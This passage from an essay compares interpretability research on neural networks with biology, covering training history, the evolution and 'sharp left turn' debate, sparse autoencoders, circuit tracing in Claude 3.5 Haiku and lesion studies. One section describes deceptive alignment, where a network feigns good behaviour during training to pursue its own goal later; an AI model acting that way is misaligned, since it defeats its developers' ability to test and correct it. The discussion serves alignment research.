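Gradient descent also modifies what is already there. It can replace a clumsy mechanism with a better one only if a series of small changes leads from one to the other. Similarly, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, they start from the predictor's weights. Training has more freedom than evolution, though. Every ancestor of a living animal had to survive long enough to reproduce, so evolution could never take the animal apart and rebuild it. A half-trained network doesn't have to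 work well, so its loss can rise for a while, and one update can change every weight. We should therefore expect trained networks to contain reused parts, but not necessarily as many as animals do.

### Explaining a mechanism by its history

If networks contain leftovers and by-products, a researcher who looks only at the finished network may mistake them for working parts. Naomi Saphra, then a postdoctoral researcher at New York University, made this argument in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay for The Gradient. She gives the example of Europeans who believed for centuries that birds felt honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in their nest and fed the chick out of Christian hospitality. Without a theory of how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved, people could not easily see that the cuckoo was tricking its host.

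Saphra thinks interpretability researchers tell similar stories when they find a tidy pattern in a trained network and assume the network uses it. The pattern may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, having mattered only early in training. It may be a side effect that never mattered. Or it may make sense only as a step towards something else, just as light-detecting cells had to evolve before complex eyes could. Such leftovers are plausible in language models because the models change so much during training. Early on, they behave much like simple tables of which words tend to follow which, and they learn more of the structure of language later.

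Her remedy is to repeat the analysis on copies of the network saved at several points in training. In an example from her own work, her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starts and found that the results fell into clusters, which handled new kinds of examples differently. The team suspected that some training runs had become trapped in a region of poor solutions, but the final networks alone could not rule out that those runs were just slower and still moving towards the better cluster. The saved copies showed that some networks did move to the better cluster, while those at the centre of either cluster became more firmly fixed in it as training went on.

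Saphra accepts that a model's training history is not enough to show that a mechanism causes a behaviour. Researchers also have to intervene, just as biologists who study antibiotic resistance expose bacteria to antibiotics. Some simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property of the input, don't need any history. Her proposal has nevertheless become part of a wider line of research, which Kendiukhov (2025) reviews as "developmental interpretability". Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025) that "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", adapting the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark about biology and evolution.

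Although Saphra borrows from evolutionary biology, her method would work equally well if training were more like growth, because it only requires that the order of events leaves traces. The leftovers in a network come from its own past, so they are more like the remains of a tadpole's tail than the human tailbone, which is left over from the history of a species. Researchers are also much better placed to study these traces than palaeontologists, who have scattered fossils and a history that happened once. Anyone who trains a network can save it as often as storage allows, then go back to an earlier copy, change the data and rerun the rest of training.

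### Did evolution miss its target?

Some AI safety researchers draw a more worrying lesson from evolution. Natural selection favours inclusive fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on copies of its genes through its own offspring or its relatives. Yet natural selection produced humans, who mostly care about other things and often use contraception. If so much selection for one outcome produced minds with different goals, perhaps training can also produce AI systems with goals their developers never intended.

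*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument its standard form. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the search that produced its shape. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and the network it produces may also be one. If it is, there are two objectives to distinguish. Programmers write down the one that training uses to adjust the network, but not the one that the network uses to choose its actions.

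Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will behave identically and earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first agent will head for the doors and the second for the red objects. Both will still be good at getting through mazes, so the second will competently pursue the wrong goal.

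Something like this seems to have happened in evolution. But Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and offer it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)".

Soares gives the evolution analogy much more weight in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Our ape ancestors could not reason about inclusive fitness, so drives such as hunger and the pleasure of sex had to stand in for it. When their descendants became able to reason about it, they kept following the drives and invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children. Soares predicts that AI systems' abilities will similarly, at some point, extend far beyond the situations they were trained in, and that the good behaviour instilled by training will not keep up. He calls this transition a "sharp left turn".

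He also gives a reason that does not depend on the example of apes. Many different tasks train a system to reason accurately in the same ways, because false beliefs lead to mistakes, which training corrects. Training has no comparable tendency to align the system's goals with those of its developers, since a good reasoner can pursue almost any goal.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that human history had causes missing from AI training. He estimates that a brain makes at least two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which evolution makes one. In most species, nearly all of this learning dies with the animal. Pope argues that human abilities took off suddenly once people could pass some of it on through culture, because knowledge then accumulated rapidly. Even if only a ten-thousandth of it survived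 each generation, culture would advance around 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model directly, rather than running billions of learning steps inside a tiny learner, deleting it and making one small adjustment to the next.

On goals, Pope disputes the common description of modern humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another, where it misbehaved. Each person alive today learned what to want in the modern world, not on the ancestral savannah, using a brain whose basic drives evolution had supplied. In Pope's terms, ancient and modern humans are different "training runs", so comparing them does not show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

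Much of this dispute depends on which part of a human being corresponds to a network's weights. If the weights correspond to the genome, Soares's comparison works fairly well, because selection shaped the genome in one environment and it now operates in another, although a genome has no goals. If they correspond to the connections in the brain, training resembles learning within a lifetime, and the developers, who choose the architecture and the reward, play the role of evolution. I find no fact about training that settles the choice, but the brain seems closer, since a network's weights produce its behaviour directly, while a genome does so only through a brain.

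Pope concludes that evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this "quite a leap". Hardly any comparison would survive if each became worthless once someone understood its mechanism and found that it did not apply directly to AI. Mowshowitz is right about the modest version of the argument from evolution, because one example is enough to show that a process which selects for one thing can produce a mind that pursues another. Hubinger and colleagues claimed little more than that. But one example cannot show how often this happens, and Soares claims that it happens "predictably". To support that, he has to rely on his separate claim that nothing pulls a system's goals in the right direction.

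The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reviewed the debate in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He agrees with Pope that evolution is not a great analogy for AI development, but thinks Pope's account of culture omits that people must also tell good ideas from bad ones and build on the good ones, as well as pass ideas on. A species that can do all of this creates new situations for itself. Humans invented condoms and ice cream, for example, rather than finding them in a new environment. An AI system that made its own discoveries could likewise face choices that its training never covered, even if Pope is right about the different training runs.

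Others dispute that evolution missed its target. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), one of the replies Byrnes lists, treats the human record as a success, since there are more than eight billion of us, a very high number for a large ape. Soares could answer that he was talking about what people want, and that their wants may yet lead them away from reproduction. Both can be right, because a drive that is only a proxy for fitness can still promote it for a long time.

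### What developers choose

Developers can notice when training is going wrong, which nobody could do for evolution. They choose the data and the objective, decide when to stop, and can train the model further if they dislike the result. In the maze example, they could add blue doors to the training data, or test the agent on blue doors before anyone used it. Soares concedes that people who can foresee such problems have a better chance than natural selection did, although he doubts that current proposals are good enough.

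Breeders have these advantages too, and they have produced dogs that herd sheep or guide blind people. But they have also produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe, because selecting for the look of the face also changed the airways. A developer who chooses an objective can make the same kind of mistake. Pomerleau's network, for example, did well in training by following the roadside grass.

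In one respect AI developers may have a harder task than breeders. Hubinger and colleagues describe a possibility they call deceptive alignment, in which a network has a goal of its own and understands what its training rewards. It behaves as its developers wish during training because this serves its own goal, and may stop once it no longer has to. More testing of the same kind would not expose such a network, and more training might not correct it. No animal has understood natural selection and behaved well to get past it, so the case for taking deceptive alignment seriously has to come from AI systems rather than from evolution.

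Some developers hope to gain more direct control over what a network learns. *Intentional design*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes using knowledge of a network's internals to shape what it learns from each piece of data. The company wants to work with gradient descent, because many earlier attempts failed by opposing the changes it was making to the network. If this succeeds, training will become much more like engineering. But developers would have to recognise what a network is learning as it learns, so they would need a reliable way to divide it into meaningful parts.

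## Are features to a network what cells are to an organism?

Biologists rarely have to argue about what the parts of an animal are, because a microscope and a suitable stain show where one liver cell ends and the next begins. A neural network has obvious parts too, such as its layers and the neurons in them (each neuron is one of the sums that a layer computes and passes through its fixed function). But an obvious part may not do anything a person can describe. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ask how best to carve a network "at its joints". They connect the early habit of studying single neurons with the neuron doctrine, the principle in neuroscience that the nerve cell is the nervous system's basic unit of both structure and function.

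### Seven arguments about curves

The best case for studying single neurons is the family of curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found in the image network InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together the neurons cover every orientation. The team gave seven arguments that the neurons detect curves.

Four of the tests for curve detectors concern what activates the neurons. When a program alters an image step by step to raise a detector's activation, it reliably produces curves. Photographs that activate the detector strongly contain curves at the expected angle, and those that activate it moderately tend to contain imperfect curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle. Artificial curves also activate it, while straight lines and sharp corners produce little response. If someone gradually rotates a photograph, one detector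 stops responding as the next in the family starts. These tests partly make up for each other's limitations. The program's images show that curves cause the response, but they might miss a second, quite different cause, which a search through thousands of photographs is more likely to find.

The other three arguments come from the wiring. The weights leading into a curve detector are positive along the path of a curve, so the neuron adds up the responses of simpler line and curve detectors along that path. The neurons that use its output respond to circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves. Finally, the team set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and the result behaved much like the learned one.

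The handwritten circuit is the most convincing of the seven arguments. Lillicrap and Kording proposed judging an explanation of a whole network by whether someone could build the network from it, and the handwritten circuit passes this test on a small scale. However, the learned detectors also have many small weights whose role the team did not understand, and the arguments don't rule out that the detectors also respond to some other, rare stimulus. Still, if every neuron were like these, the comparison with cells would be well supported.

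### More features than neurons

Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share a subtle shape and found that they don't. The images that activate the neuron most show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

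The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activation across several neurons. Two neurons can hold three features, for example, if the patterns point in directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can read off how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the feature's corresponding number and adding the results. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. Many networks set negative values to zero, which leaves only A. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each come out at half their true strength. The scheme therefore works well when the features rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons polysemantic, since the first neuron's activation depends on all three features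 and the second's on two.

Large networks have far more room for this because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always almost at right angles, as in Fisher's model of evolution. Features at right angles don't interfere with each other. With 10,000 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by about 1%.

Sharkey and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have found neurons with mixed responses in brains too. The neuron doctrine therefore faces a similar problem in neuroscience, where it originated.

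### How researchers extract features

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that someone trains on the activations of the model under study. It turns a list of activations h into a much longer list z, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

z = TopK(W₁h + b₁)
ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between h and the reconstruction ĥ. The limit on active entries prevents the autoencoder from copying h into part of z, so it must represent each pattern of activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each entry in z is a candidate feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it.

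Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used such autoencoders to find plural features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The model normally follows "the men in the park" with a plural verb, but it produced a singular verb when the researchers removed the plural features from its activations for "men". Manipulating the features for singular nouns had less effect, which suggests that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default.

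A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a model but not how the model computed them. A transcoder has the same structure but predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input, so researchers can use it as a stand-in for that layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method based on cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. This merges features that would otherwise repeat the same job in successive layers. In one example, it shortened a chain from an average of 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders to 2.3.

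### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues applied the method from its companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its neurons process the information at each token, and separate attention layers move information between tokens. The researchers replaced all the neurons with 30 million transcoder features and left the attention layers unchanged.

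The replacement is imperfect. On a smaller model, a similar transcoder led to the same next token as the original in only half of a set of moderately difficult cases. For each prompt, the researchers therefore added corrections, called error nodes, for the difference between the two. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which determine where information moves. The corrected version produces the same output as the original on that one prompt, but may compute it differently.

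The researchers could then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which. A feature's contribution to another is its activation times the weight between them, so a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least influential parts of the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by a fifth. The researchers then group related features by hand.

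In the graph for the example about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to favour the answer "Austin". The Dallas features also favour "Austin" directly, but more weakly. Lindsey and colleagues note that this arrangement, in which one element acts on another both directly and through an intermediate, is common in biology. The biologist Uri Alon calls it a coherent feedforward loop.

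The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt was still about Dallas.

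In another case study, the model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Although the model produces one token at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there led the model to write a different line that ended in "habit". In a test with 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

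Some features are active in surprising contexts. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one set of features to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. When asked how it did this, the model describes carrying the one, as people learn to do at school. The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes ends at minute 45. It also helps the model predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, because adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. Nothing in the transcoder's training marked these cases as related, so this is good evidence that the feature captures something the model reuses.

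Comparisons across languages provide similar evidence. When the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features the researchers had classed as multilingual are active in all three. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language.

These examples come from the quarter or so of prompts on which the method worked well. In one failure that Ameisen and colleagues describe, a user asks for malicious software in scrambled spelling and the model refuses. The graph consists almost entirely of error nodes for the scrambled words, so it cannot show why the model refused. In another, the model has to choose the year the Second World War ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph shows that the model answers "B" because a feature marks that option as correct.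 It does not show how the model picked out 1945, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

The experiments on the original model also test the graphs only roughly. The researchers usually altered whole groups of features and chose the layer where the change had the largest effect. They fixed the groups and labels before they saw the results, so wishful labelling does not easily explain the swap from Austin to Sacramento. But Ameisen and colleagues found that their replacement model predicts the effects of a change fairly well one layer later and much worse many layers later. The case studies show that the groups of features correspond to something real in the model, but they provide less support for the idea that any single one of the 30 million features is a natural part of it.

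### Features split in the researcher's list

A cell has a membrane, which separates its contents from its surroundings whether or not anyone observes it. Cells also reproduce by dividing, and many can live in a dish without the rest of the animal. Some cases are awkward, such as muscle fibres, which form when many cells fuse, but biologists can say exactly what makes them unusual.

A feature is a direction among a network's activations. It has no clear boundary like a cell's membrane, because any direction close to it would respond to nearly the same inputs. It also cannot exist outside the network, whereas a cell can live in a dish. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a feature as anything in a model that represents a concept humans can interpret. That definition refers to the people who study features, but something can be a cell whether or not anyone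 has a word for what it does.

When researchers train a larger autoencoder or transcoder on the same model, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. The researchers' list of features changes, but the model stays the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and looked for a feature that was active in all of them. They found only features that each covered some of the prompts, and these became narrower as the transcoder grew. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the features of a first, which broke a feature for Einstein down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Cells differ from features in this respect, because a stronger microscope shows a biologist more detail inside each liver cell but doesn't change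 how many cells the biologist counts.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. It pairs the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible and counts a pair as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 45 degrees. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B, using autoencoders with 131,000 features. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

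Many of the unshared features made sense. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder was unrelated. Some types of autoencoder agree much more than others, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders had found that over 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose nevertheless conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

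Paulo and Belrose found that two runs agree less when the autoencoders are larger. This counts against one possible explanation of their results, that the model has millions of real features and each autoencoder has room for only some of them, so two runs find different ones. If that were so, larger autoencoders should agree more, since each would contain a bigger share of the total. The explanation could still hold if there are always finer features to find, but this would make features even less like cells.

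Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a better defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the features which reappear from one autoencoder training run to the next carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word, while the others matter little individually. These unstable features tend to lie in the same regions of the activation space, although every run divides those regions up differently. Independent autoencoders therefore agree more than the number of matching features suggests, but much of their agreement is on regions rather than individual units.

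Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers cannot check a list of features against them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got around this by making artificial data from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, that researchers test their tools on a working language model with a known set of basic parts.

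### DeepMind lowers the priority

The day before the Haiku study came out in March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that they couldn't compare the features the autoencoders found with a model's true features, and they doubted whether "true concepts" exist in a model. They had decided instead to test whether autoencoders were useful.

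The task was to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful, including prompts disguised by tricks absent from the training examples. One method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the activations, fitted to labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector based on one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A detector based on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed about half the gap between that detector and the probe.

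The features did help the team notice flaws in its data, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could do this as well. Smith and colleagues still saw autoencoders as a useful tool for exploring puzzling behaviour, but they no longer expected them to transform the field and thought it had invested too much in them.

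The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to part of this reasoning. He argued that even an autoencoder that divided a model perfectly into understandable concepts might classify new prompts no better than an ordinary probe. He has a point, since a doctor can detect a fever with a thermometer, and that isn't evidence against the idea that organisms are made of cells. The DeepMind results mostly concern how useful autoencoders are as tools, but one is also evidence about the features themselves. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations did worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the features had left out something relevant.

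### Was the neuron a mistake?

Solinsky and Pakhomov, who used autoencoders to study plurals, argue in a November 2026 paper that the biological term "neuron" helped to mislead researchers. Because nerve cells are real objects, they say, the term encouraged researchers to treat a position in a list of activations as a real object too, and to expect it to mean something. They cite an image network in which one neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers.

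They consider such mixtures unsurprising. A network could store "noun", "singular" and "animal" in three separate positions, or store each as a different blend of all three, and it would behave identically given suitable changes to the later weights. The network with two weights in a row had the same kind of freedom. This freedom explains polysemantic neurons even in a network with enough neurons, whereas superposition depends on a shortage.

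But the argument works only where the calculation is linear. The network applies a fixed nonlinear function to each neuron's sum separately, so it matters how information is distributed among the neurons. Solinsky and Pakhomov accept that this concentrates some of the meaning in single neurons, and recent evidence suggests that the amount may be large.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders for models with between 1 and 27 billion weights and found that many of the features were close copies of single neurons in the original model. These copies made up a small part of each transcoder's list but were active so often that they accounted for about half of all feature activity in the later layers. They were also much more stable than the other features, and made up most of those that reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder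 from a different random start. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, which is close to the number of units in the layer it imitated (20,480, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately). In one type of transcoder, many of the features that weren't copies had stayed close to the random directions they started from.

This does not restore the neuron doctrine. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features when strongly active, but their weaker activations often had several meanings. Some concepts appeared only in the transcoders. For example, on a Russian prompt about the colour red, one model used three polysemantic neurons, while the transcoder had features specifically for red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such features. They also say that another type of transcoder had a substantial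 number of recurring features that were not copies of neurons, but they did not investigate these features.

In one respect, neurons resemble cells more closely than features do, because they exist before anyone analyses the network and everyone who counts them gets the same number. A neuron can also have several functions and still be comparable to a cell. A liver cell stores sugar, makes bile and breaks down drugs, but it counts as one cell because biologists define cells by structure rather than function. Researchers turned from neurons to features because they wanted parts with one understandable function each, but organisms don't divide neatly into such parts either.

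### The search for better units

Some researchers think the units are manifolds, which are smooth shapes such as curves and surfaces within the space of activations, rather than single directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) looks for these manifolds by finding small groups of directions that are active together and tracking the position within each group. On this view, the curve detectors in InceptionV1 might be one feature with an adjustable angle rather than a family of separate features. The paper is about images, and warns that the same method may not suit language or video.

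Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the weights instead of the activations. Their method, developed mainly at Goodfire, writes each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one direction v in its input and writes one direction u to its output. For any input, the model should need as few pieces as possible, and it should work about equally well whichever of the others are switched off. During training, a search program looks for the combination of unneeded pieces that harms the model's performance most when switched off, and the method adjusts the pieces to reduce that harm.

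This requirement discourages splitting one general piece into many narrow ones, each for a different context. After such a split, only one of the narrow pieces would count as needed in any one context, but the search program could leave several of the others switched on, and together they would push the output too far and in the wrong direction. In a language model with 67 million weights, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers increased the number available eightfold, whereas the number of features in their transcoders grew almost in step with the space available. The method also works on attention layers, where it found pieces that span several attention heads, the units into which designers divide those layers.

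The model is tiny by current standards, and the pieces do not yet fully account for it. With only the needed pieces switched on, it predicts text about as well as the original did after a tenth of its training. Its resistance to damage is also limited. A standard measure of the difference between two models' predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.8 after the search program had taken 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that pieces that met all their requirements would be strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms. They add in a footnote that this assumes a network of realistic size has such mechanisms.

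## Do the experimental methods of biology work on neural networks?

Biologists did useful experiments on brains before they agreed on what brains are made of. In 1861, thirty years before the neuron doctrine was named, Paul Broca linked a patient's loss of speech to damage at the front of the left side of the brain. Interpretability researchers can also experiment on neural networks while they disagree about what the basic units are, and most of their experiments have a counterpart in biology.

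Neuroscientists record from a brain by placing electrodes near some of its cells or by measuring blood flow in a scanner. To record from a neural network, a program only has to save its activations. Recording shows what activity accompanies a stimulus, but not whether that activity has any effect. To test this, neuroscientists stimulate cells with electric current or light. Interpretability researchers set activations to chosen values, as they did when they replaced the activations representing Texas with those representing California in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

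Biologists also study what happens when a part is missing, by examining patients with brain damage, making lesions in animals or knocking out genes. The counterpart in a neural network is ablation, in which a researcher replaces the output of a neuron, a feature or a whole layer with zeros, or with its output on an unrelated input, and sees what the network can no longer do. Anatomists draw wiring diagrams by cutting nervous tissue into very thin slices and tracing the cells from one slice to the next. A neural network already comes with its wiring diagram, because the weights list every connection and its strength.

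Even when these methods work perfectly, their results show only so much. Stimulating a part shows that it can cause a behaviour, though it may never do so normally. Removing a part can stop a behaviour without showing what the part does. Cutting a radio's power cord silences it, for example, but the cord doesn't select the station. A wiring diagram shows only which parts could affect one another. Scientists hope that many such results will together explain how a system works. They can't check this with brains, because nobody knows how a brain works, but they can check it on a machine that people designed.

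### A radio and a microprocessor

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined such a check. He studied how cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on the subject, but it seemed to him that the more facts they collected, the less they understood. He wondered how his colleagues would repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components.

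Biologists trying to understand a radio would begin by buying a large supply of identical working radios and sorting the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, to see what stopped the music. One laboratory would find that a long extendable metal object was essential and name it the Most Important Component. Another would find radios that needed a graphite object instead. After a long controversy, somebody would discover a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. An engineer would recognise the two objects as aerials for different wavebands.

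All these findings are true, and some would help with repairs, since a burnt part is easy to spot and replace. But if several parts were intact but wrongly tuned, the biologists could not repair the radio, because the fault would not show in the parts' appearance or connections. Lazebnik thought biology lacked a formal language like the engineer's circuit diagram, which gives the values needed to calculate what a radio will do.

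Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, replied that biologists can edit a genome without deeply understanding the organism, much as programmers hack software. This is a fair point if the aim is to change an organism. It also means that a successful edit to a genome or a network is weak evidence that whoever made it understands the system.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches). Jonas and Kording used a simulation based on this wiring diagram to run ten seconds each of the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and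 *Pitfall*, with nobody playing, and treated the games as three behaviours of an animal.

Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because electrical engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. The researchers wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead towards this description.

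For the lesion study, they forced the transistors to stay on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. The damage had no effect for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 transistors were essential to two of the games, and 186 to only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The games are programs that the chip reads from memory, and the transistors do basic jobs such as adding, which one game may need during its first moments when another does not. A neuroscientist who found 186 such cells in a brain might well conclude, wrongly, that some of them were specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

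Larger lesions can give more sensible answers. In an earlier thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014), a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those without a picture all have a damaged video card. The finding is correct, but it doesn't explain how a video card produces a picture.

The other analyses of the chip gave similarly mixed results:

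- **Wiring.** An algorithm that sorts parts by their connections found several "types" of transistor in the region around the registers. Some of the groups matched real roles, such as holding a value from one step to the next, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
- **Tuning curves.** Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel. Jonas and Kording show five of them, none of which has a direct part in setting the brightness.
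- **Correlations.** Most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet larger groups were far from independent. Neuroscientists see the same pattern in brains.
- **Regional averages.** The average activity of each region had rhythms that looked like brain waves. They were by-products of the computation.
- **Influence between regions.** A statistical method that tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's found some real influences. It also missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in *Pitfall* and linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.
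- **Summary patterns.** When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of the patterns tracked the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording had recorded everything without error, so more data would not have helped. They concluded that these methods, at least in the simple form they used, fell well short of producing an understanding of the chip. The results also looked surprisingly like those from real brains, which suggests that a familiar-looking pattern is poor evidence that researchers have found how a system works.

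Lesions are more promising in neural networks than in the chip. The chip is a general-purpose machine, so it had no mechanism specific to *Donkey Kong*. A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, and some weights may matter more for one ability than for others. Researchers can also choose inputs that isolate a task. Jonas and Kording thought their lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running.

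### The worm's wiring diagram

Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of one animal since 1986, when John White and colleagues in Cambridge published the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They combined it with lesions, killing single cells with a laser, to identify the neurons that make the worm back away from a light touch on the head. But nobody could work out the rest of the worm's behaviour from the diagram. It doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next cell, or how strongly, and it leaves out chemical signals that spread between cells and change how whole circuits respond.

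An artificial neural network's wiring diagram has none of these gaps. It gives the sign and strength of every connection, and we know exactly what function each neuron applies. That is enough to run the network, just as the chip's diagram was enough to simulate the chip, but Claude Opus 5.5's mistake about the satellite photographs shows that it is not enough to explain the network.

### When other parts compensate

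Lesions to the processor made its transistors look more specialised than they are. In a neural network, ablation more often misleads by making an important part look unimportant.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. First, they translated the layer's output directly into the model's scores for the next word, which gave the layer's own contribution to the score of the most likely word. Second, they ablated the layer, ran the rest of the model, and measured how far that score fell.

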